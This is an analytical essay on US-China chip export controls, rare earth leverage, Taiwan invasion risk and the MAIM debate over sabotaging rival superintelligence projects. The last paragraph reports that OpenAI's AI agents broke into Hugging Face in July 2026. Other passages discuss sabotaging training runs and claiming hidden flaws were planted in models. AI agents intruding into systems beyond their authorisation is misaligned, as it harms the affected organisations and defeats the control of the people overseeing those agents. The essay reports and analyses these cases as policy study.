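China's leverage will shrink if other countries learn to do without its minerals. Suppose a chip restriction is worth 5 units to Washington and a Chinese mineral cut-off would do it 8 units of harm, so it would rather give up the restriction than face the cut-off. If new suppliers reduce the harm by a fifth each year, it falls to 6.4 after one year, 5.1 after two and 4.1 after three. The harm is then less than the restriction is worth, so the threat no longer works. A Chinese government that foresees this has a reason to use the threat early.

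The later danger is that once buyers had other sources of minerals, China would have fewer ways to respond to a chip restriction short of sabotage or force. Washington might also tighten the chip controls further once it had less to fear from retaliation. Each time China restricts mineral exports, it brings that situation closer, because companies that have paid to find another supplier tend to keep it. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) describes research which found that firms hit by the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. That research covers ordinary goods, and new mines and refineries usually take longer. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer, but Japan still took about a decade to reduce China's share of its rare earth supply from around 90% to 60%.

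China's dependence on foreign chips may shrink over the same years. If Chinese factories learn to make enough advanced chips before the West replaces Chinese magnets, Beijing will need its leverage less by the time it loses it. The reverse order would be dangerous, because Beijing would lose that leverage while Chinese memory and lithography still lagged. Neither side can forecast the timing well, and both have reasons to exaggerate their progress.

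### The United States under embargo

China's rare earth controls also put the United States under a partial embargo. Washington threatened to escalate with the 100% tariff and the software controls, then made concessions. It also invested in its own supply. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to put $400 million into MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. In October the United States signed a minerals agreement with Australia. From 1 January 2027 American defence companies may no longer buy Chinese magnets, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

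Trump said in November 2026 that the US would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) calls this overly optimistic, which seems right given China's large share of refining.

The United States responded to China's restrictions on magnets with much the same mixture of threats, bargaining, evasion and self-reliance that China has shown over chips, and did not go to war. Trump's demands for Greenland, which has large rare earth deposits, do not seem to be an exception, because he first proposed buying the island in 2019, before the magnet dispute, and has mostly given military reasons.

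The American case is encouraging about how great powers behave when they can end an embargo by making concessions. Washington could get more magnets by lowering tariffs and postponing a rule, and no American leader had to fear that a dysprosium shortage would leave the country permanently at China's mercy. Washington has made Beijing no comparable offer for Nvidia's best chips.

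## Whether the controls make an attack on Taiwan more likely

The chips that Washington withholds from China are made mostly in Taiwan, which China claims. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculations for AI, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Chinese leaders were threatening Taiwan with force decades before AI chips were in demand, so the controls are at most one cause of the danger. They could add to it by changing what China would lose and might gain in a war.

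### Who depends on the factories

The "silicon shield" is the idea that dependence on Taiwan's chip factories deters China from attacking the island. The phrase can mean that China would hold back because its own economy needs the chips, or because the United States needs them badly enough to fight for Taiwan.

The controls have reduced China's dependence on Taiwanese chips but not America's. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* warns that Chinese leaders might conclude that a war would hurt the American economy more than their own, which could make them more willing to start one.

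American dependence on Taiwan has grown with the AI boom. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan and that OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first chip. The Wall Street Journal opinion article *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argues that a country trying to win the AI race cannot let its main rival control the industry behind it. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries about where such reasoning could lead the United States.

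Arguments like the Journal's may deter Beijing, but they also give it a grievance. US intelligence agencies report that China already believes the US is trying to use Taiwan to hold back China's rise. Taiwan is also joining the controls. In October 2026 its economy minister told Bloomberg that Taiwan would add AI chips and servers to its list of controlled goods, which would make unauthorised shipments to China a crime.

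### The case for a shrinking window

In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick made the best-known argument that the controls endanger Taiwan. Because the controls deny China the best Taiwanese chips, they argue, China has less to lose if Taiwan's factories stop. America's lead in AI depends on having far more of those chips, and American factories are unlikely to make the country truly independent of Taiwan before 2030. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to pull permanently ahead, an attack could both bring unification and narrow the AI gap. It would narrow the gap less as factories opened elsewhere, so China would have a reason to act soon.

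The political calendar adds to their concern. Xi has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, and the Party congress late that year may be his last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most in Beijing's decision about whether to attack Taiwan, and they do not predict a war over chips. They list reasons Xi might wait, including a weak economy, corruption scandals in the military and the possibility that he thinks AGI is overhyped. Their argument depends on a belief that Chinese leaders have shown little public sign of holding.

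### What a cut-off would do to the AI gap

Rough figures are enough to test the claim that China could narrow the gap this way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five American companies held 71% of the total, so American companies owned at least 14 million. The Institute for Progress expects 6.89 million B300s in 2026, each about 2.4 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Those would add about 16.5 million H100-equivalents and bring the American total to about 30 million.

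The institute estimates that China has 4.6 million chips, including those it rents abroad. Without the rented chips, it has perhaps 3.5 million. Chinese factories might add 0.4 million in 2026 if Huawei reaches the top of the institute's range.

Suppose Taiwanese production stops at the start of 2027. The table assumes that both countries' yearly additions would otherwise double each year. The United States would start from 16.5 million in 2026 and China from 2.5 million in 2027, roughly what the institute's forecast implies without rentals. After a cut-off, the United States adds nothing, and China adds only what its own factories make, which also doubles every year.

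| End of year | US, Taiwan producing (millions) | China, Taiwan producing (millions) | US advantage | US after cut-off (millions) | China after cut-off (millions) | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 3.5 | 8.6× | – | – | – |
| 2027 | 63 | 6.0 | 10.5× | 30 | 4.3 | 7.0× |
| 2028 | 129 | 11.0 | 11.7× | 30 | 5.9 | 5.1× |

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right that a cut-off would narrow America's lead over China in computing power. By the end of 2028 the lead would still be about fivefold, instead of nearly twelvefold. But China would also have little more than half the computing power it would have had in peacetime.

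On these assumptions, China would not overtake the United States until early 2032, five years after the attack. Even that date is generous to China, because it leaves out any chips the United States could get from Arizona, Samsung or Intel. It also assumes that Chinese factories could keep doubling their output in wartime without foreign parts, and that nobody would replace Taiwan's factories within five years. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) cites an industry study that estimated replacing them would take at least three years and $350 billion. Three years after the attack, China would have about 9 million H100-equivalents and the United States about 30 million.

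American laboratories could also get more chips without new production. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. A government at war could take chips from advertising and online shopping and give them to AI developers. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, doubling the laboratories' share would make up for about five months of lost growth.

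An attack would therefore help China in the AI race only under fairly narrow conditions. If 30 million H100-equivalents are enough to build an AI that gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, cutting off new chips would come too late. If such an AI is decades away, Chinese factories may catch up without a war. An attack makes sense only if such an AI needs much more compute than the United States already has and would arrive before China could make enough chips itself. Chinese leaders would have to be confident of both before starting a war on these grounds.

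### What China would lose

A blockade of Taiwan could cut American output by 11% and Chinese output by 16%, according to a 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association that Finviz describes. A RAND study cited by McCallion estimated that a year of severe war between the United States and China would reduce American output by 5% to 10% and Chinese output by 25% to 35%. In both estimates China loses a larger share of its output, which contradicts the idea that a war would hurt America's economy more.

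China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year, so a 16% loss would be about $3.2 trillion, more than 60 times what China's Big Fund for chips raised in 2024. To be worthwhile as industrial policy, a war would have to bring China benefits larger than that loss.

The older estimates probably understate the damage to the electronics industry. The study behind the three-year replacement figure assumed that a year's stoppage would cost Taiwan's contract chipmakers $42 billion in sales and the makers of electronic devices $490 billion. TSMC alone had sales of more than $120 billion in 2025.

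### Seizing, destroying or blockading

Some Chinese commentators have called for taking Taiwan's chip factories. McCallion quotes an economist who said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. But captured factories would probably not run. A sudden shutdown damages equipment, which takes months or years to repair. An industry count also found at least 50 chokepoints in the chip supply chain, most of them in the United States or allied countries. Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, adds in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* that the factories need Taiwanese workers and daily support from foreign suppliers, and that chip designers would no longer trust TSMC with their plans.

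This is a good answer to the fear that China would capture America's lead, but not to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument, which only requires the factories to stop. The same point also means that a Taiwanese threat to wreck the factories would deter China only if China wanted to run them.

Destroying the factories would be much easier than capturing them intact. It would also be irreversible, so Beijing could not offer to restore the supply in return for concessions. If Beijing's only aim were to slow American AI, sabotage or a strike on a few buildings would achieve it with far fewer troops than a full-scale invasion, which makes sense mainly for a government that wants the island.

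A blockade is easier to adjust and end than an invasion. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, imagine one in 2027 that starts with months of intermittent live-fire exercises around Taiwan. China demands to inspect ships and aircraft, insurers warn carriers away, and food and fuel run low. Chinese state-backed buyers then offer to buy 51% of TSMC, and Beijing promises safe passage if Taipei accepts. Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely and doubt that ownership would bring full control, since engineers could refuse to work or quietly damage equipment. The scenario would still leave Washington with the difficult decision of whether to fire first.

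Of the three, a blockade most resembles China's restrictions on minerals, because Beijing could tighten it, relax it or lift it in exchange for concessions. Only a long blockade would do much to slow AI progress. Under the table's assumptions, three months without Taiwanese chips in 2027 would deprive the United States of about 8 million H100-equivalents, but the country would still end the year with an almost tenfold lead over China in computing power. The immediate damage to the American economy would give Beijing more leverage than the lost AI progress.

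### Why chips may not decide the matter

The strongest objection is that China wants Taiwan for political reasons unrelated to chips. Xi has tied his legacy to unification, and he warned during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. Another Council on Foreign Relations article argues that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost.

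China's chip policy also suggests that it is not counting on Taiwan's factories. Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that this would be an odd policy for a government that planned to capture those factories. But China would also lose less if the factories stopped production, which supports part of the argument that the controls make an attack more likely.

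McCallion argues that the silicon shield, the protection Taiwan gets from China's need for its chips, is weak in any case. If losing the chips would deter Beijing, it will wait until it no longer needs them, and if Beijing is willing to accept a war with the United States, losing them will not stop it. The controls make no difference if Beijing would accept that war. They do matter if it is waiting until it can do without Taiwan's chips, because they push China to reach that point sooner, though their limits on chipmaking tools also slow it down.

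For now, China has a lot to lose from an attack on Taiwan. The controls don't cover most of the chips in phones, cars and household goods, and many of those chips come from Taiwan. In 2025 the Chinese company Xiaomi launched a phone with a processor that it had designed itself and that Taiwan's TSMC made with a 3-nanometre process. Customers in China accounted for roughly a tenth of TSMC's revenue that year.

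China also uses many Taiwanese AI chips despite the controls, because its developers still rely on American-designed chips and TSMC makes nearly all of these. During a war, Chinese companies could keep using the chips in their own data centres, but they would probably lose access to rented ones immediately.

### Dependence as a deterrent

In his 2023 chapter, Pottinger proposes keeping China dependent on imported chips by letting most chips flow to China while restricting the machines and parts it needs to make its own. Chinese leaders would then know that a war would cut off supplies they could not replace. He thinks Xi would start a war only if he were optimistic about its costs, and that continued dependence might make Xi less optimistic.

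American policy has combined restrictions on chipmaking equipment with restrictions on chips, and Pottinger's proposal separates them. Equipment restrictions keep China dependent on foreign chips, but chip restrictions take away the supply it would be afraid to lose. By his reasoning, the H200 licences should have helped protect Taiwan, although China has taken very few of the chips.

Copeland's theory of trade expectations suggests a weakness in this plan: China would have less reason to protect its imports by keeping the peace if it expected the next rule to stop them. Restrictions on its chipmaking equipment might convince it that such a rule was coming. Pottinger himself writes that Beijing "does not yet fear" the shield and that chips are unlikely to be a primary factor in a decision to invade.

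### How likely an attack is

In its latest assessment, published in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judges that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. It says they would prefer to get the island without force and recognise that a landing would be extremely difficult and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. It expects Beijing to weigh, among other things, the readiness of Chinese forces, politics in Taiwan and the chance of American intervention. The passage on Taiwan mentions chips only as something the world would lose in a war.

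Some critics found the assessment too mild. The Washington Times (2026) reported that it minimised the threat from China, and The National Interest (2026) complained that it hedged on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis. According to GDN Online, the Pentagon had sounded more alarmed in late 2025, when it said China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. The assessment and the Pentagon's statement are compatible, because a military can prepare for a war that its government never orders.

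Outside experts tend to worry more about a blockade than an invasion. In a CSIS survey published in January 2024, most of the American and Taiwanese specialists thought China was able to quarantine or blockade Taiwan, but only about a quarter of the Americans, and fewer of the Taiwanese, thought it was able to invade. The survey is nearly three years old, and it measured ability more than intention. The German Marshall Fund considers neither an invasion nor a blockade imminent or inevitable, and expects Beijing to keep trying to coerce Taiwan without open war.

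Forecasts that give dates have a mixed record. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the Pacific, told the Senate that the threat to Taiwan could materialise within six years. That period ends in a few months, and the intelligence agencies no longer expect an invasion then. Davidson gave his warning before the chip controls, so the concern about 2027 did not start with them.

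### Moving the factories to Arizona

TSMC opened its first advanced factory in Arizona in late 2024 and began making 4-nanometre chips there in early 2025, including chips for Nvidia. By May 2026 it was still the only one of six planned factories operating, though the Stimson Center reports that a high proportion of its chips work. Bloomberg reports that TSMC has since raised its planned American investment to $265 billion.

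The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Taiwan has called moving 40% of its chip capacity "impossible", and shortages of workers and water could slow construction. The factories also need advanced packaging nearby. When Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote, chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade could have left American-made processors unfinished.

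Moving chip production out of Taiwan could create a dangerous period, because China would see well in advance that American dependence on the island was ending. Suppose factories elsewhere could meet a tenth of American demand in 2027 and half of it in 2031. A cut-off of Taiwanese supply would stop nine-tenths of America's new chips in 2027 but only half in 2031. A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI would therefore have a reason to act early, much like a declining state in the theory of preventive war. McCallion sees a similar problem with an American military build-up in the region, which takes years to complete and lets Beijing see in advance that its chances will get worse.

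If Beijing mainly wants Taiwan itself, the Arizona factories give it a reason to wait, because the United States will have one less reason to fight for the island once it can make its own chips. Many Taiwanese understand this, and the Stimson Center finds that American pressure to move production has reduced their trust in the United States. Since unification seems to be Beijing's stronger motive, the move to Arizona could make an attack less likely in the next few years and more likely later, the opposite of what Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear.

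### How much the controls add

Without the controls, the United States would still depend on Taiwan for AI chips and would probably have more of them than China. The controls widen that gap and reduce China's stake in Taiwan's chip factories. They also give Chinese leaders evidence that Washington wants to keep their country behind, which might matter more than the other two effects if it convinced them that waiting was hopeless.

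An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose the yearly chance of an invasion or blockade is 2% if Chinese leaders do not expect a decisive American victory in AI, and 4% if they do. If there is a 15% chance that they come to expect one, the overall yearly risk is 2.3%. If the controls were responsible for half of the increase, they would add 0.15 percentage points to the yearly risk.

If that expectation would make an attack ten times as likely instead of twice as likely, the overall risk would be 4.7%, and the controls would account for about 1.35 points of the increase instead of 0.15. Doubling seems more plausible, because an attack would do China so much harm and leave the United States with a large lead in compute for years. But a war over Taiwan could become nuclear, so even an extra 0.15 points a year is a serious risk to weigh against a few months of delay in Chinese AI.

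The risk could also grow as China's remaining stake in Taiwan's output shrinks. The November rule reduces that stake by restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Many of these chips are made in Taiwan, and the companies would otherwise lose access to them in a war.

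## The threat of sabotage against a leader's AI projects

A war over Taiwan would slow American AI, but a state whose main aim was to slow it could attack the AI projects directly, at much lower cost and perhaps in secret. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of such attacks could keep any country from racing to superintelligence. They named this standoff MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because it expects the other to destroy it in return.

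### What the weaker state fears and what it could do

A country that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that an American promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem, because nobody could punish the winner for breaking its promise. Rivals also have reason to fear a failed project, because the builders might lose control of the system and the damage would spread beyond their borders.

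Hendrycks and his co-authors see the greatest danger in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A small lead could then grow very quickly.

A worried state would start with espionage. It could then interfere covertly with a rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and later physically attack data centres or their power supply. The most severe step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis explains in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that escalating gradually gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker learn whether milder measures are enough.

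The threat of sabotage deters a leader that expects to lose its project before finishing it, because racing would then gain it nothing. Sabotage is meant to prevent harm, whereas nuclear retaliation avenges it, so Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China would be attacking a stronger country with thousands of nuclear weapons, while Iran was much weaker than the United States and had none.

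### Chip controls within the same strategy

The 2025 proposal also recommends restricting chips. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes the proposal's three parts as nonproliferation, competitiveness and deterrence. Nonproliferation includes preventing the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips, and is aimed largely at terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Competitiveness, which concerns China, means making sure that no other country reaches superintelligence first.

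Controls meant to keep AI chips from terrorists can be narrow. They require records of who has the chips and checks that nobody diverts them, but they don't require Tencent to have fewer chips than Google. A government with only this aim could let China buy large numbers of chips, as long as the buyers could account for them. The American rules depend mainly on a chip's performance and the buyer's home country, so they restrict the whole Chinese industry.

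Controls of that kind make it harder to keep deterrence stable. In a comment on a critical essay, someone who appears to be one of MAIM's authors wrote that the gap between countries matters more than how advanced either one is. If the gap were sure to stay small, neither side would have much reason to sabotage the other. Successful chip controls widen the gap, which strengthens the motive for sabotage that the rest of the strategy is supposed to contain.

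Chip restrictions also make the vulnerability less mutual. Washington could threaten to destroy Chinese data centres in retaliation for an attack on American ones, but if Beijing already expects to lose the AI race, it would not give up much by risking them. Washington would have to threaten something China values more, and the dispute would then extend beyond AI.

China deterred the United States for decades with far fewer nuclear warheads, so a state with fewer chips might also feel safe enough to tolerate the controls if it could reliably cripple the leader's projects. That might reconcile the two halves of the strategy, but Washington would have to leave its most valuable industry open to Chinese attack while holding back China's, and it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to that.

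Beijing may also see export controls as a form of sabotage. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage against AI progress "beyond export controls". If export controls count as either, a Chinese official could present interference with an American training run as retaliation in kind.

### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025 Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, broke the argument into three claims and put a probability on each. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

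1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). This means that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power.
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The first two claims alone give 42%, which is more relevant to whether a rival might do something desperate. Minor sabotage that delays a laboratory by a few weeks would not count towards that figure, so the chance of some sabotage should be higher.

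Chip controls affect how likely the first two claims are to be true. A wider gap makes American dominance easier to imagine, which makes the first claim more likely. Delaney doubts the second partly because China hopes to stay close behind, but he notes that a shortage of compute could prevent this even if China had the same models. Chip controls may also have the opposite effect, because Chinese researchers who lack chips may bet on other methods, pay less attention to the American approach and fail to see a breakthrough coming.

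The table shows what happens if controls raise the probability of each of the first two claims by ten percentage points, an invented figure. In the third row, the United States also becomes less willing to back down, perhaps because its larger lead makes victory look close.

| Case | China sabotages | US then backs down | US presses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's figures | 42% | 25% | 17% |
| Controls raise the first two claims to 80% and 70% | 56% | 34% | 22% |
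| The third claim also falls to 45% | 56% | 25% | 31% |
| China judges American resolve well | 42% | 34% | 8% |
| The same fears harden both governments | 42% | 21% | 21% |

The headline estimate can stay the same while the world becomes much more dangerous. In the third row it is still 25%, although the chance of a confrontation in which neither side gives way has almost doubled.

Delaney treats the claims as "largely independent", although he also writes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. Multiplying the probabilities is correct without independence, as long as each one is conditional on the claims before it. The result can be wrong if the last 60% is only a general guess about American resolve. Suppose China would attack 80% of the time if the United States would back down, and 30% of the time if it would not. China would attack 60% of the time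 overall (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), but mostly when the attack would work, as in the fourth row. In the last row, whatever convinces Beijing that superintelligence is worth fighting over also convinces Washington, so China attacks 50% of the time when the United States would yield and 75% of the time when it would not.

All these numbers are judgments, and Delaney's are a year old. He expected China's awareness of AI to grow, and the state security minister's 2026 warning about American models fits that. He also thought Chinese officials might find talk of total dominance too futuristic to act on, and their public statements still give little sign that they believe it.

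### Where to draw the line

A government that wants to deter a rival has to make clear which actions it is trying to deter. This is harder with AI than with a missile launch, because AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a salami-slicing problem, because the leader can advance in steps too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AI systems designing its successors without people would be a clear enough red line. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

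The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody takes down a power grid by accident, whereas an AI company can approach full automation of its research by doing its normal work a little better each month. Abecassis also objects that the proposed line comes too late, since there may be very little time to react between an AI that writes software on its own and one that improves itself. But an earlier line would cover much harmless work, because a model built to be good at programming is also better at AI research, and developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

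Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If it were faster, states could agree to draw lines earlier. Abecassis would draw them much earlier still, at the making of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres, which are easier to monitor. That would stop frontier development altogether instead of policing its last stage.

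### What rivals can see

Even a well-chosen red line is useless if a rival can't tell who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies would watch chips, compute and data centres and could miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. A government might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

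When a threat is rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, that intelligence agencies would notice it 90% of the time, and that they would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when the rival was not close. Then only about a third of alarms would be real. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually be attacking for no reason, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late. Arnold fears that each side would know the other was making this calculation, and might strike early because it expected to be attacked.

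Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility into rivals' AI projects is dangerous, but they think any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They want rivals to open their projects to inspection, and they think the threat of sabotage would give rivals a reason to do so. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies, yet is supposed to use the threat to get the inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as ordinary data centres, but governments usually resist that kind of blackmail.

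Sabotage is probably easier for China than for the United States for now. Arnold and Hendrycks both describe security at American laboratories as lax, while Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. The chip controls make sabotage even harder for the United States if they push Chinese developers to hide their computing.

### Whether a state would carry out the threat

China would have to consider how the United States might retaliate against an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be far more provocative. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer some risk of American domination to a large risk of nuclear war.

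Within days of the MAIM proposal, the research organisation RAND published one of the first critiques of it, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). The paper warned that each government would study the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr has since summarised its other objections, which were that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. He now proposes making AI systems and societies more resilient instead of threatening to slow a rival, as does *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026).

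Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the RAND researchers mistake self-defence for aggression, since the country seeking total dominance is the one that upsets the balance. They also deny that MAIM creates the danger, because frightened states would consider sabotage anyway. In their view, agreed warnings and gradual steps would make sabotage less likely to escalate. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that states would stay calm without MAIM. It is less convincing once officials adopt sabotage as a doctrine, because they then have plans, budgets and access to rival networks that a crisis would give them reason to use.

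Training a large model is now ordinary business and bombing a data centre is an act of war, but these norms could also change. Supporters of MAIM point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. However, it became thinkable only after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a government that waits for an equally clear demonstration of superintelligence may act too late for sabotage to work.

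Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation than a missile strike. States already spy on each other's companies and break into their networks, and a training run that goes wrong for unclear reasons doesn't oblige a government to retaliate. If chip controls lead to sabotage, covert interference is therefore much more likely than a missile strike. But secrecy makes sabotage harder to use as a warning, because a state that thinks its own engineers made a mistake has no reason to slow down.

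### How much delay an attack could cause

Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined leader. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In war games about AI that Abecassis took part in or studied, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, and both continued their projects at a slower pace.

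The growth rates used earlier to estimate Chinese delays can also convert damage into lost time. If a leader's computing power grows fivefold a year, losing 11% of it sets the leader back about 26 days. An attacker would have to destroy about 55% to cause a six-month delay, the shortest that Delaney counts. These figures exclude damage to equipment that is harder to replace than chips, such as large electrical transformers, and loss of trust in the AI models. Delaney suggests that an attacker could claim to have planted hidden flaws in a model, which might make the victim's armed forces afraid to use it even if the claim were false.

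The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a state from trying to build superintelligence. Rehman and his colleagues observed that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try. If superintelligence is worth 1 to a state, trying to build it costs 0.2 whether or not the attempt succeeds, and halting is worth nothing, the state will race unless sabotage works at least 80% of the time. If the rival would also have an even chance of winning and inflicting a loss of 1 whenever the state halted or failed, sabotage would have to work 87% of the time. Fear of a rival therefore makes a state harder to deter, whether it is the leader or the follower.

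A leader can lower the odds of sabotage by spreading its AI training over many sites, hiding them or putting them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily, that protecting them would take time and money the leader needs for the race, and that doing so anyway would reveal its intentions to rivals. They advise leaving such sites exposed, and Delaney lists what this would involve, including building in remote locations where an attack would kill fewer people.

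Delaney's list also includes stopping short of the highest level of computer security, so that rival governments can still see what AI projects are doing. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping AI from terrorists. A laboratory could in principle keep out criminals while remaining open to a superpower's spies, but it could not control who got the model from the spies. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with chip controls. If Chinese spies can copy an American model whenever it looks dangerous, the remaining American advantage is the number of chips available to run it, and Washington would have even more reason to restrict chips.

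### Following closely instead

A state that expects to catch up within months doesn't need to attack the leader. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal a leading model's weights. The author who replied to them counted theft as a form of sabotage because it also narrows the gap. Theft is much less dangerous than other forms, though, because it leaves the leader's project intact.

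Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a short lag will stay harmless. If automated research made AI progress ten times faster, a seven-month lag would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace. Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields. He thinks a scientific discovery will still need years of testing and manufacturing before it changes the balance of power.

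Much of the disagreement about MAIM is over this forecast. If Mazarr is right, China can follow at a distance and has little to gain from sabotage. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, following works only until research is largely automated, and then fails, perhaps within months. Chip controls matter most in the second case because automated research runs on chips. A country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could run far fewer artificial researchers, even with a stolen copy of the same model. The controls would then have removed China's peaceful option of following the leader when China most needed it.

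### Russia

Russia's AI industry can't compete with the American or Chinese one, so Russia can't hope to follow the leader closely. Delaney suggests that it may have more reason than China to attack a leader's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

Several of the restraints on China are weaker for Russia. It has few large AI data centres to lose, and Western countries have already cut most of their trade with it. Its standing as a great power depends heavily on its nuclear arsenal, which superintelligence might neutralise. European governments also accuse Russia of a campaign of arson and cyberattacks since its invasion of Ukraine, so covert sabotage would not be new for it.

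But Russian leaders would face the same American retaliation as Chinese ones, and they have an alternative to sabotage. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, which Russia can use for free as long as China keeps up with the United States. A Russian government might therefore tolerate a close contest between the two countries more easily than an American victory. If so, chip controls on China could worry Russian leaders as well as Chinese ones.

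Loosening the chip controls would not remove Russia's motive for sabotage, because Russia would still be far behind in AI. A bargain between the United States and China would not bind Russia either. Russia could even hope that the two countries would blame each other for its attack, since AI makes it easier to imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a threat can deter without proof of who is behind it, but a victim that retaliates against the wrong country may start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

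### Attacks so far

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's frontier AI project to slow it down. Of the hostile steps a state might take against such a project, only espionage is publicly documented. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

Data centres have been targets in an ordinary war. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. These were commercial cloud sites close to the fighting, and the attacks do not seem to have been meant to delay an AI project. Still, they make it harder to think of strikes on data centres as unthinkable.

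OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, with no government behind the attack. Wildeford and Delaney had warned that attacks by AI systems could be impossible to attribute. In this case, OpenAI identified its agents within days and said so. If an American company's AI agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe the company's explanation.

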